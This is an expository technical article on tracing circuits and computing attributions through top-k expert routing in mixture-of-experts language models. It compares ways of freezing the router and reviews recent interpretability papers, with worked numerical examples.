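# Circuit tracing and attribution through top-k expert routing

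## Sparse expert layers and attribution graphs

A mixture-of-experts language model is a transformer whose feed-forward layers consist of many parallel networks, the experts, of which only a few run on any given token. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token, the residual stream, through a stack of layers that each add their output to it. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. Feed-forward layers, also known as multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, work on each token separately. A dense model applies the same feed-forward weights to every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model has a router, usually a single linear map, that picks a handful of experts for each token in each layer. The attraction is cost. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of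 them on a token, according to Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*

Circuit tracing is an attempt to describe how a model got from one prompt to one output, using a graph whose nodes are intermediate quantities and whose edges show how strongly each one contributed to the next. A widely used version, which Anthropic published in March 2025, assumes ordinary feed-forward layers.

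### How an expert layer computes its output

Take the vector $x$ that enters the layer for one token. The router gives each of the $N$ experts a score and keeps the $k$ highest. A softmax turns the kept scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer returns the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs:

$$s = W_r x + b_r, \qquad S = \mathrm{TopK}(s, k)$$

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

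Here $E_i$ is expert $i$, $s_i$ its router score, $g_i$ its gate weight, and $S$ the set of selected experts. Experts outside $S$ do not run.

A small change in a router score can make the layer's output jump, which causes problems later. Suppose a layer has four experts, $k = 2$, and router scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. The layer selects the first two experts and weights them 0.73 and 0.27. If the third score rises while everything else stays fixed, the output doesn't change until that score passes 1.0. Expert 3 then replaces expert 2 at the same weight of 0.27, so the output jumps by 0.27 times the difference between the two experts' outputs. The gap that expert 3 had to close, 0.1 here, is the selection margin.

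A gradient contains no trace of that jump. Yoon and colleagues write out the derivative of the next-token loss $C$ with respect to a router score, for as long as the selected set does not change:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i} = g_i \, \nabla_{y} C \cdot \bigl(E_i(x) - y\bigr) \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i} = 0 \ \text{ for } i \notin S$$

For a selected expert, this derivative measures how the loss would change if the mixture gave that expert's output more weight. For an unselected expert, it is zero, however close the expert came to being selected. In the example, Expert 3's derivative is exactly zero at a margin of 0.1, and would still be zero at a margin of 0.0001.

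### Variants that matter for attribution

Layers differ considerably in size. The first four rows below follow Yoon and colleagues. The figures for Kimi K3, a much larger model, come from *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a fast implementation of that model's expert layer.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | none |
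| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | none |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | none |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 |

Layers with 256 experts are also common now. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 have that many, and the model in *Multi-View Latent MoE* (2026) selects 8 of 256. Even choosing 8 of 128 experts allows about 1.4 trillion different sets in a single layer, too many to study one by one.

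A shared expert runs on every token, and the layer adds the expert's output to the sum of the routed experts' outputs. For attribution, the shared expert behaves like an ordinary dense feed-forward layer and raises no new problems.

Models differ in whether they apply the softmax before or after selecting experts. According to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), OpenAI's reference implementation of gpt-oss-20b normalizes the incoming vector, scores 32 experts, picks four and then applies softmax to those four scores alone. Other models convert all $N$ scores before selection. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes the general procedure. A softmax or a sigmoid turns every score into a positive number, and the layer keeps the $k$ largest, then either rescales them to sum to one or leaves them unchanged.

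With a softmax and rescaling, the order makes no difference, because the common denominator cancels and the gate weights equal those in the formula above. Without rescaling, the order matters. The weights in the example become 0.57 and 0.21, and both shrink as the score of the unselected third expert rises. That expert never runs, but it affects the output through the denominator, so the output has a nonzero derivative with respect to its score. A claim that unselected experts have no influence within a fixed selected set should therefore be checked against the model's code.

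Many recent routers select on one number and weight by another. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), which trains small models with the routing scheme of DeepSeek-V3, states the rule compactly. With $p_i = \sigma(s_i)$, the sigmoid of the router score,

$$S = \mathrm{TopK}_i\,(p_i + b_i,\ k), \qquad g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j}$$

Each expert has a correction bias $b_i$ that is the same for every token. Training adjusts this bias outside gradient descent to even out how often the experts run. Suppose two experts compete for one place, the first with $p = 0.60$ and a bias of −0.08, and the second with $p = 0.50$ and a bias of +0.05. The layer selects the second because its biased score is higher, 0.55 to 0.52, but computes its gate weight from the unbiased 0.50. An explanation of why an expert ran must therefore include the bias, as must the selection margin, which is the gap between biased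 scores, but an account of how much the expert contributed once selected must not.

Kimi K3 combines this rule with normalization after the mixture. According to Li and colleagues, the routed experts read a 3,584-dimensional projection of the 7,168-dimensional input. The layer sums their weighted outputs, divides the sum by its root mean square, projects the result back to full width, and then adds the shared experts' outputs. The division makes each routed expert's contribution depend on the others. For example, removing an expert with a large output shrinks the denominator, which makes the remaining contributions larger. The routed output therefore splits into one independent term per expert only if the analyst treats the denominator as a constant, as attribution graphs do with normalization elsewhere in the model.

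### Patching and gradients

The most direct way to find out whether a component matters is to change it and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a base prompt and a contrasting source prompt, inserts the component's activation from the source run into the base run, and records how much the output changes. This measures the component's actual causal effect but requires one forward pass per component. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) add in *Matryoshka Attribution* that components' effects may not combine linearly, so a complete account of $n$ components would take $2^n$ passes.

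Attribution patching estimates the same effect from a gradient. It multiplies the difference between the component's two activations by the derivative of the output score $\ell$ at the base prompt:

$$\bigl(h(b) - h(s)\bigr)\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}\Big|_{b}$$

where $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ are the activations on the base and source prompts. One backward pass covers all components at once, but the estimate is good only as far as the model is close to a straight line between the two activations.

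Integrated gradients reduce that error by averaging the derivative over many points on the straight line from source to base. The method then multiplies this average by the same difference. For a function without jumps, the attributions to all the inputs add up to the total change in output, apart from the error of using finitely many points.

Arora and colleagues compared these estimates with a method that learns which components to keep, on a benchmark of four dense models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The learned method significantly outperformed every baseline they tuned, including integrated gradients. Most work still uses gradients by default because they take little compute.

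### The attribution graph in a dense model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution graph to show how components feed into one another, which a separate score for each component does not show. Nearly every step in constructing the graph helps make the path from one node to the next linear.

They begin by changing the units. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated concepts, which makes them poor nodes for a graph that people are supposed to read. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input $h$:

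$$z = f(W_{enc}\, h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

The activation function $f$ and the training objective keep most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry is a feature, and researchers infer its meaning from the texts on which it activates most strongly. The better-known sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it reads (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). A transcoder maps the layer's input to its output, across the nonlinearity, and can replace the layer.

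Ameisen and colleagues prefer cross-layer transcoders, whose features read at one layer and write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest one for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on an average token. Per-layer transcoders need less compute, and Hanna and Ameisen use them in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), with 163,840 features per layer, on Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features reproduce individual neurons rather than reveal new structure, based on 13 transcoders, all for dense models.

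Replacing a model's feed-forward layers with transcoders does not fully reproduce its behavior. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, the 18-layer model gave the same top next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, using only those the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add an error term to every transcoder output, equal to the real layer's output minus the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that set how much each token draws on earlier ones) and the normalization denominators at their values from the original run. On that prompt, every activation and the final output then match the original exactly.

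Freezing is what makes the edges exact. An attention head sums linearly transformed vectors from earlier tokens, weighted by its attention pattern. The pattern itself depends on the vectors nonlinearly, but once it is a constant, the head is a linear map. Normalization divides a vector by a number that depends on the vector, and with that number constant it is linear too. The nonlinearity of the feed-forward layers now sits inside the features, and the graph has a node at each of those. What lies between two nodes is linear, so the direct effect of a source feature on a target is a plain product:

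$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ the vector it writes, $e_t$ the vector with which the target reads, and $J$ the linear map between the two places, through residual connections and frozen heads. (A cross-layer feature needs a sum of such terms, one for each layer it writes to.) The target's input before its activation function is the sum of its incoming edges, apart from constant bias terms. In practice, Hanna and Ameisen send the target's reading vector backward through the frozen model, and a single backward pass yields all its incoming edges. Even on the 14-billion-parameter model, a whole graph takes a minute or two.

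An attribution edge is exact only for the model with its attention weights frozen. If a head has an attention weight of 0.8 on a value of 5, and an earlier feature supplied 2 of those 5, then the feature's share of the head's output with the weight frozen is exactly 1.6. But if removing the feature would also lower the attention weight to 0.5, the head's output would fall from 4 to 1.5, a drop of 2.5. The edge omits the other 0.9, which comes from the change in attention weight.

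The raw graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it by influence. They take absolute values of the edges and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to one, which gives a matrix $A$. Adding up paths of every length gives

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

and a node's influence is its total path strength to the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The default keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence and the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because the procedure discards signs, a node that strongly opposed the output ranks as high as one that supported it.

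Error terms are also nodes, with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that run entirely through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit. It is the fraction of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence, that comes from features or input tokens rather than errors. In a representative example from Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. Per-layer graphs tend to have longer paths, and each extra step can introduce an error node.

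Neither score shows that the original model works the way the graph does. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and compared the effects on later features with the graph's influence values. They used constrained patching, which holds some layers' outputs at preset values. The rank correlation over 20 prompts was 0.72, which is decent support at short range. When they perturbed the original and replacement models in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged over further layers.

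A known limitation of freezing parts of a model is that the attribution graph cannot explain how those parts were computed. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model continues with "Sally". The graph shows little more than an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The model attended to that "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph leaves this out because the attention pattern was frozen. Ameisen and colleagues report many such cases, some of which left the graph "essentially useless".

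### A selection computed from the activations

In an expert layer, the model also uses its own activations to select a set of experts. A researcher could record this set and freeze it, as is done with attention patterns. Attention patterns and normalization denominators vary smoothly, so their derivatives can be restored if needed, but the selected set has no useful derivative because it stays constant over a whole region of inputs and then changes abruptly. The change brings in an expert whose neurons and features were not in the graph.

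*Multi-View Latent MoE* notes that after an intervention in an early layer, even rounding-level differences can change later top-k decisions. Averaging gradients along a path does not solve the problem. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) points out that the sampled points may already use different experts, and the summed derivatives can still miss the effect of switching from one selected set of experts to another.

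For most tokens, the choice of experts makes little difference. Yoon and colleagues replaced the selected set of experts in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 sampled alternatives of the same size, on correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. On the 79% of tokens where the alternatives were confident, the best set raised the probability of the right next token from 99.6% to 99.8%. On the 7% where they were least confident, it raised the probability from 40.2% to 60.6%. Picking the best of 33 sets after the fact makes the alternatives look better than they are, but the choice of experts clearly can decide a token, and these may well be the tokens that someone would want to trace. Tracing them requires deciding whether to replay the original selected sets, replay both the sets and their gate weights, or let the router choose again.

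## Choosing what to hold fixed in the router

Under free routing, the router recomputes its selected sets and gate weights whenever activations change, as it does in ordinary use. Under fixed selection, the researcher replays the selected sets from the original run and lets the model recompute the gate weights within them. Under fixed gate, the researcher replays both the sets and the weights, so each expert layer becomes a sum of $k$ known networks with constant coefficients. On the original prompt, all three give the same activations and output. They differ in how the model responds to a change, which is what an attribution describes.

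### What each choice keeps

Let $c_i(x)$ be what expert $i$ would add to some output logit if its gate weight were one. The layer then adds $f = \sum_{i \in S} g_i c_i$. For a small change in $x$ that leaves the selected set alone, the product rule gives

$$df = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in S} g_i \, dc_i}_{\text{output term}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \in S} c_i \, dg_i}_{\text{weight term}}$$

The output term comes from changes in what the selected experts compute, and the weight term comes from changes in the proportions in which the router mixes them. Fixed gate keeps only the output term, and fixed selection keeps both.

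The weight term has a simple form when the gate weights are a softmax over the selected scores. In that case $dg_i = g_i(ds_i - \overline{ds})$, where $\overline{ds} = \sum_j g_j\, ds_j$ is the average score change weighted by the gates. Substituting this gives

$$\sum_{i \in S} c_i \, dg_i = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,(c_i - f)\,(ds_i - \overline{ds})$$

which is the covariance, under the gate weights, between what the experts contribute and how much their scores rise. Raising every selected score by the same amount therefore does nothing. The term is also small when the selected experts push the logit about equally, or when one of them holds nearly all the weight, and in those cases fixed gate loses little. If $k = 1$ the single weight is always one and the term vanishes altogether (though not in layers that leave their softmax weights unrescaled after selection).

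A larger change, from $x$ to $x'$, can also replace the selected set $S$ with another set $S'$. Let $\tilde g_i$ be the weight that expert $i$ would have at $x'$ if the layer had kept $S$, and let primes mark other values at $x'$. The total change then splits exactly:

$$f' - f = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,(c_i' - c_i) + \sum_{i \in S} (\tilde g_i - g_i)\,c_i' + \Bigl[\sum_{i \in S'} g_i' c_i' - \sum_{i \in S} \tilde g_i c_i'\Bigr]$$

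The bracket is the selection term. It is zero when the set stays the same, and only free routing includes it.

For example, suppose a layer has three experts with router scores of 2, 1 and 0.9, which would contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a logit before weighting. With $k = 2$ and a softmax over the selected scores, the layer selects experts 1 and 2, weights them 0.731 and 0.269, and adds 2.462 to the logit. Under fixed selection, the derivative with respect to the first score is $0.731 \times (3 - 2.462) = 0.393$. Under fixed gate, the derivative is 0 because the weights are held constant.

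Raising only the third score by 0.2 makes expert 3 replace expert 2, and the output falls by 0.907 to 1.555. It drops by 0.807 at the instant the third score passes the second, then by about 0.1 more as expert 3's weight keeps growing. Both frozen treatments give a change of exactly 0, and so does the gradient under free routing, because expert 3 isn't running at the original scores.

An intervention inside a model usually changes more than one score. Suppose a researcher strengthens an earlier feature, and this raises the first and third scores by 0.2 each and expert 1's contribution from 3 to 3.1. The three treatments then give effects that differ even in direction.

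| Treatment | Replayed from the original run | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gate | selected set and gate weights | +0.073 |
| Fixed selection | selected set | +0.152 |
| Free routing | nothing | −0.636 |

The output term is 0.073, the weight term adds 0.079, and the selection term subtracts 0.788. A researcher who saw only the figures computed with expert selection frozen would conclude that the feature supports this logit, but strengthening the feature by this much lowers the logit when the model runs normally.

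Removing an expert raises the same difficulty. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) measures how much one expert's contribution restores the model's recall of a fact. To remove an expert, it suppresses that contribution but keeps the routing observed in the run, without adding a replacement or rescaling the remaining weights. The paper calls the results "conditional fixed-routing quantities". In the example, removing expert 2 this way lowers the output by 0.269. Rescaling expert 1's weight to one after the removal would instead raise the output by 0.538. If the router replaced expert 2 with the next-best expert, expert 3 would get a weight of 0.250, expert 1's weight would rise to 0.750, and the output would fall by 0.711. Each of these figures is a defensible "effect of expert 2", so readers need to know which procedure was used to interpret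 a reported effect.

### Gradients and forward passes need separate treatment

Circuit tracing in dense models usually freezes values in the backward pass. Hanna and Ameisen use PyTorch's detach operation on the attention patterns and normalization denominators, so the gradient calculation treats them as constants. Detaching the gate weights in the same way gives the fixed-gate gradient.

If a researcher runs attribution patching on an expert model and leaves the router untouched, the gradient treats the selection of experts as fixed. The top-k operation returns a list of integer expert indices, which carry no gradient, so automatic differentiation passes through the gate weights and ignores the choice of experts. At the original prompt, the gradient is therefore the same under free routing and fixed selection. In the feature example, both predict a change of 0.152.

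Patching experiments and integrated gradients evaluate the model at points other than the original prompt. The router chooses experts again at those points even if it is detached, because detaching does not change the forward pass. To hold the selection fixed, the researcher has to store the expert indices from the original run and substitute them in every later run. A fixed gate also requires doing this with the weights. Under fixed selection, the researcher should recompute the weights using the model's own rule. For instance, if the layer takes its softmax over all $N$ scores before selecting, the denominator still has to include the unselected experts.

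### How this differs from freezing attention

Holding the gate fixed is similar to how attribution graphs already treat attention, since attention heads and expert layers both compute a mixture with softmax weights. Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing attention patterns on the grounds that researchers can first explain the model's behavior given those patterns, then separately explain why it attended where it did. But freezing the patterns can hide a word's role. When their model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly by shaping attention patterns.

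Freezing an attention pattern, however, drops a smooth term. Every earlier token has some positive weight, so a gradient that includes the pattern accounts for even the tokens with little weight. If the layer mixed all three experts with a softmax, as an attention head would, the output would start at 1.589, and raising the third score by 0.2 would lower it by 0.149. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.140. With top-2 selection, the same change in score lowers the output by 0.907, but the gradient predicts no change.

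Freezing a top-k router leaves out both the smooth effect of changes in the gate weights and the jump in output when the router selects different experts. Letting gradients flow through the gate weights restores only the smooth effect.

The size of the jump depends on which experts are swapped. With a softmax over the selected scores, the incoming expert gets the outgoing expert's weight, so the jump in the example is $0.269 \times (-2 - 1) = -0.807$. If the two experts compute nearly the same thing, the jump is small. In routers that add a correction bias for selection only, the two experts' biased scores are equal at the swap, but their unbiased scores generally aren't, so the incoming expert gets a different weight from the one it replaces. The weights of all the other selected experts also jump.

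### Why finer steps do not recover the jump

Integrated gradients may not solve the problem, even though some of its sample points will fall where other experts are running. Its completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the total change in output, depends on the gradient theorem, the rule that integrating a function's slope along a path gives the change in its value.

*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) points out that the original justification for that rule required only that the function be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, which isn't enough. The standard counterexample is Cantor's staircase, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 even though its slope is zero almost everywhere. Ordinary networks with ReLU activations (which output zero for negative inputs) don't have this problem in practice, because a ReLU's slope jumps at zero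 but its value does not. A top-k router's output is not continuous, so it doesn't meet even the original conditions.

*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* states what the integral does deliver. Let $f(t)$ be the output along a path from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ that crosses selection boundaries at $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_J$ and is smooth in between. Then

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \bigl[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\bigr]$$

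where $\tau_j^-$ and $\tau_j^+$ denote the values just before and just after a boundary. The proof takes a few lines. On each smooth stretch, the integral of the slope equals the change in value across that stretch. Adding up the stretches gives the total change except for the gaps between the end of one and the start of the next, and those gaps are the jumps.

Adding more sample points makes the estimate of the integral more accurate, but the estimate still omits the sum of the jumps. A jump has no width, so samples on either side of it measure only the slopes there, however closely they are spaced. When the third score in the example rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the slope is 0 for the first half of the path and close to −1 for the second. Two samples, at 0.95 and 1.05, give an estimated change of −0.101, and so would a million, but the true change is −0.907. Adding second derivatives doesn't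 help either, because the paper proves that their total correction shrinks toward zero as the steps get finer.

Recovering the jumps requires evaluating the function itself on both sides of each boundary. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) does this for ensembles of models by splitting the function into a continuous part and a piecewise constant part and attributing each. It assumes that every discontinuity is perpendicular to a single input axis, as in a decision tree that splits on one variable at a time, so each jump can be credited to that axis's variable. Router boundaries don't have that form. Expert 3 displaces expert 2 when $s_3$ exceeds $s_2$, and for a linear router that boundary is perpendicular to the difference between the two experts' rows of router weights, which generally mixes every coordinate of the input. Even in terms of scores alone, the credit for a jump could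 go to whatever raised $s_3$ or to whatever lowered $s_2$, and calculus doesn't determine how to divide it.

### Measuring the gap in a real model

In *The Attribution Contract*, Nguyen (2026) tested how much of integrated gradients' failure in a mixture-of-experts model comes from the router's selection of experts. The paper argues more broadly that an attribution has no definite meaning until its user has specified five things: the score being attributed, what stays fixed, the output being explained, the process that generated it, and the features eligible for credit. Deciding whether to hold the routing constant is part of specifying what stays fixed.

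The main experiment used OLMoE-1B-7B on 60 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The model generated up to 16 tokens per answer. Nguyen attributed each generated token's logit to the input embeddings, along a straight path from a baseline of all-zero embeddings. Under free routing, the router chose experts again at every step of the path. Under fixed selection, every step reused the expert sets selected for the real input, while the gate weights varied freely. The experiment did not include a fixed-gate condition.

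Nguyen's measure of failure is the completeness residual, the part of the output change that the attributions leave unaccounted for. With $A_i^{(t)}$ the attribution to input $i$ for generated token $t$, $f_t$ that token's logit, $x$ the input and $x_0$ the baseline, the residual for one question is

$$\frac{\sum_t \bigl|\sum_i A_i^{(t)} - \bigl(f_t(x) - f_t(x_0)\bigr)\bigr|}{\sum_t \bigl|f_t(x) - f_t(x_0)\bigr|}$$

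A residual of zero means that the attributions add up exactly, and the residual can exceed 100% when they overshoot. Under free routing, the median residual was 56% with 20 integration steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Under fixed selection, it fell smoothly from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Fixed selection gave the lower residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200.

The direction of the result is hard to doubt, since both conditions use the same model and questions. It is less clear how much of the residual comes from jumps. If the integral had converged and only jumps remained, the free-routing residual would settle at a constant as the steps got finer. The residuals of 56, 121 and 47 haven't settled, so some of the residual must be error from sampling the path too coarsely. Free routing makes that error worse because each switch of experts also changes the slope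 abruptly, and a coarse grid can miss whole stretches between switches. Freezing the selection removes both the jumps and this added error, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Nguyen checked the code on a linear model, where integrated gradients has a known exact answer, and matched it to within one part in 100,000. That rules out a large error in the integration. A linear model has no router, though, so the check does not cover the replay of selected sets.

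Smaller pilots on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B gave qualitatively the same results. The free-routing residual was large and erratic, and freezing the selection changed it substantially but did not bring it down to a low, stable level. Nguyen also mentions other architectures on which the residual is close to zero under fixed selection and stable under free routing, but gives neither their names nor any figures, so that claim is weak evidence for now.

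For contrast, Nguyen ran Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that starts from masked text and gradually fills in the words. The order in which it fills them in is also a discrete choice, but the attribution replays the order from the original generation, so nothing is reselected along the path. The residual mostly declined with more steps, from 26% at 128 steps to 18% at 256 for the base version, and to 13% at 2,048 for the instruction-tuned one. Because the two models differ in size, training data and much else, Nguyen compares only the shapes of the curves.

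### Fixing the selection changes the function

A lower residual under fixed selection does not by itself mean a better explanation of the model, because replaying the selected sets defines a different function. That function matches the model at the real input but can differ from it at any other input. At the zero baseline, for example, the replayed experts process a vector that the router might never have sent them.

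It therefore matters which kind of routing the baseline run uses to compute $f_t(x_0)$ in the residual. Nguyen's integration rule samples the path at the right-hand end of each step, so it never evaluates the baseline, and $f_t(x_0)$ has to come from a separate forward pass. For the fixed-selection condition, Nguyen does not state whether this pass replayed the selected sets or let the router choose.

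In the three-expert example, the residual depends heavily on how the baseline value is computed. The input is the original state, and the baseline is the state with the strengthened feature. Integrating under fixed selection gives attributions that add up to −0.152. If the baseline value also comes from fixed selection, the change to explain is −0.152 and the residual is 0%. If it comes from free routing, the attributions are the same, but the change to explain is +0.636 and the residual is 124%.

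If the baseline pass in Nguyen's experiment replayed the selected sets, the residual must approach zero with enough steps, up to rounding. The decline from 37% to 17% is then mainly evidence that the frozen function is smooth enough to integrate, and tells us little about the freely routed model. If the router chose freely at the baseline, the finding is stronger, because attributions computed with frozen sets came within 17% of the model's actual change. We can't tell from the figures which baseline was used. A sampling error proportional to the step size would have fallen from 37% to about 9% over the same increase in steps, so something slowed the decline. The cause could be a constant mismatch at the baseline, rounding in the experiment's 16-bit arithmetic, or a frozen function that is still too rough for 200 steps.

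*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* reports that fixing the sets of experts selected in later layers removed almost all of a gradient method's prediction error. It warns that this drop does not estimate what share of the original effect passed through the router, because fixing the sets also changes the effect being predicted.

Completeness may also be the wrong test for many purposes. Nguyen ran deletion and insertion tests on OLMoE, removing or restoring input tokens in order of their attribution and measuring how fast the output score responded. The attribution order beat random orders on 91% of the generated tokens under deletion and on 78% under insertion. Its advantage was only weakly related to the completeness residual, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22. A random order is a weak baseline, but the result shows that attributions can miss a large part of the total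 change and still rank the input tokens usefully.

It is not known whether freezing the selection would change that order. Nguyen measured how much two other changes to the setup affect the ranking of prompt tokens. The rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.57 when the log-probability was attributed instead of the logit, and 0.63 when the model's own earlier output was removed from the eligible features. There is no such figure comparing free routing with fixed selection, although it would be more useful to a practitioner than the residual.

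### Matching the treatment to the question

Holding the gate fixed is suited to explaining how an output arose, given the experts that ran and their weights. In the example, it attributes 2.193 of the 2.462 to expert 1 and the other 0.269 to expert 2, and the shares add up exactly. Because the coefficients are constants, it also preserves the linear edges that an attribution graph depends on. However, an earlier feature whose main role was to steer the router gets little or no credit, much as "National" did in the acronym graph.

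Fixed selection is better for measuring sensitivity to small changes, where the balance between the selected experts is part of what the researcher wants to know. Its results hold for the real model only if the change would not have altered which experts are selected, which can be checked using the selection margins. In the three-expert layer the margin is 0.1, so raising the third score by 0.05 relative to the second leaves the selection unchanged, while raising it by 0.2 alters it. In a deep model, the check has to cover every later expert layer that the change reaches.

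Predicting how an ablation or edit will affect the model in use requires a forward pass with free routing, because a gradient taken under free routing contains no more information about expert switches than one taken under fixed selection. Running the same intervention under all three treatments takes two extra passes and separates the effects of gate weights and expert choice. The difference between the fixed-gate and fixed-selection results measures the effect of changes in the gate weights, and the difference between the fixed-selection and free-routing results measures the effect of choosing different experts. In a model with several expert layers, each difference also includes the resulting changes in later layers.

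Papers do not always state which treatment they used. The appendix of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* presents preliminary attribution graphs for Qwen and Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts models without specifying how it handled the selected sets or the gate weights. Readers therefore can't tell whether a missing edge into an expert layer means the earlier feature had no effect there or acted through the router.

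## Building an attribution graph through expert layers

With the gate fixed, an expert layer has constant coefficients, so most of the construction for dense models carries over. A researcher records the original run, chooses the nodes, computes the edges between them, adds error nodes for whatever the nodes miss, and prunes the graph. The hard part is choosing the nodes, because some choices hide which expert did the computation.

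### From a recorded run to an edge

In one forward pass, the researcher records the selected experts' indices and gate weights for every token and expert layer, along with the attention patterns and normalization denominators that a dense model's graph also needs. The routing data takes little space. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B selects 8 experts per token in each of its 40 layers, which comes to 320 indices and 320 gate weights per token.

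Each expert is a small feed-forward network. Its neuron $u$ has an activation $a_{iu}$ and an output direction $d_{iu}$, the vector that the activation multiplies. Leaving out bias terms, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(x) = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_u g_i\, a_{iu}\, d_{iu}$$

so the neuron adds $g_i a_{iu} d_{iu}$ to the residual stream. Frozen attention heads and normalizations carry that vector onward through a linear map $J$, and a target node $t$ reads the result with a vector $e_t$. The direct effect of the neuron on the target is therefore

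$$A_{iu \to t} = g_i \; a_{iu} \; \bigl(d_{iu}^{\top} J\, e_t\bigr)$$

The last factor is the alignment between the neuron's output direction and the target's input direction. In the three-expert example, expert 2 had a gate weight of 0.269. If one of its neurons has an activation of 4 and an alignment of 0.5 with the target, the edge is 0.269 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.538. A neuron with the same activation and alignment in expert 1, whose gate weight was 0.731, would have an edge of 1.462.

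*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, defines the dense edge in much the same way, with the model's nonlinearities frozen. In an expert model, the router must also be frozen, or $J$ will include paths through the gate weights of the layers in between.

The gate weight appears only in a neuron's outgoing edges, because the router scales an expert's output but not its input. When the source and target are at different tokens, the edge uses the gate weight recorded at the source's token. The router has no incoming edges.

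Only part of this edge depends on the prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) splits dense transcoder circuits into input-dependent and input-invariant terms. A similar split works here for connections that run directly along the residual stream. Apart from the normalization scale, the alignment depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it even for experts that did not run. The gate weight and activation must come from the recorded run.

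Edges from the same expert can cancel each other. Suppose the target is the logit from the earlier example, to which expert 2 adds a total of 0.269. If one of its neurons adds 0.538, the others must add up to −0.269. Pruning uses the absolute values of edges, which would sum to at least 0.807 for expert 2, three times its net contribution.

Longer paths multiply gate weights together. If a layer selects eight experts with equal weights, each gate weight is 1/8, and a path through three such layers carries a factor of 1/512. There are many more of these longer paths, so their total effect can still be large, but each one contributes little and is easy to prune.

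### Neurons as nodes

The most direct option is to use the neurons inside the selected experts as nodes, which avoids training a substitute network. Each node then belongs to a known expert on a known token, and its outgoing edges include the recorded gate weight.

According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by Shabalin and Piotrowski, each of the 30 layers in Gemma 4 26B-A4B has a shared expert with 2,112 neurons and 128 routed experts with 704 neurons each, 8 of which run on each token. That makes 7,744 active neurons per token in each layer, or about 4.6 million candidates for a 20-token prompt. A cutoff has to reduce this number, and the error node then contains the neurons it removed. Unlike a transcoder's error, this error has no unexplained content, because the researcher knows every omitted neuron and can put it back.

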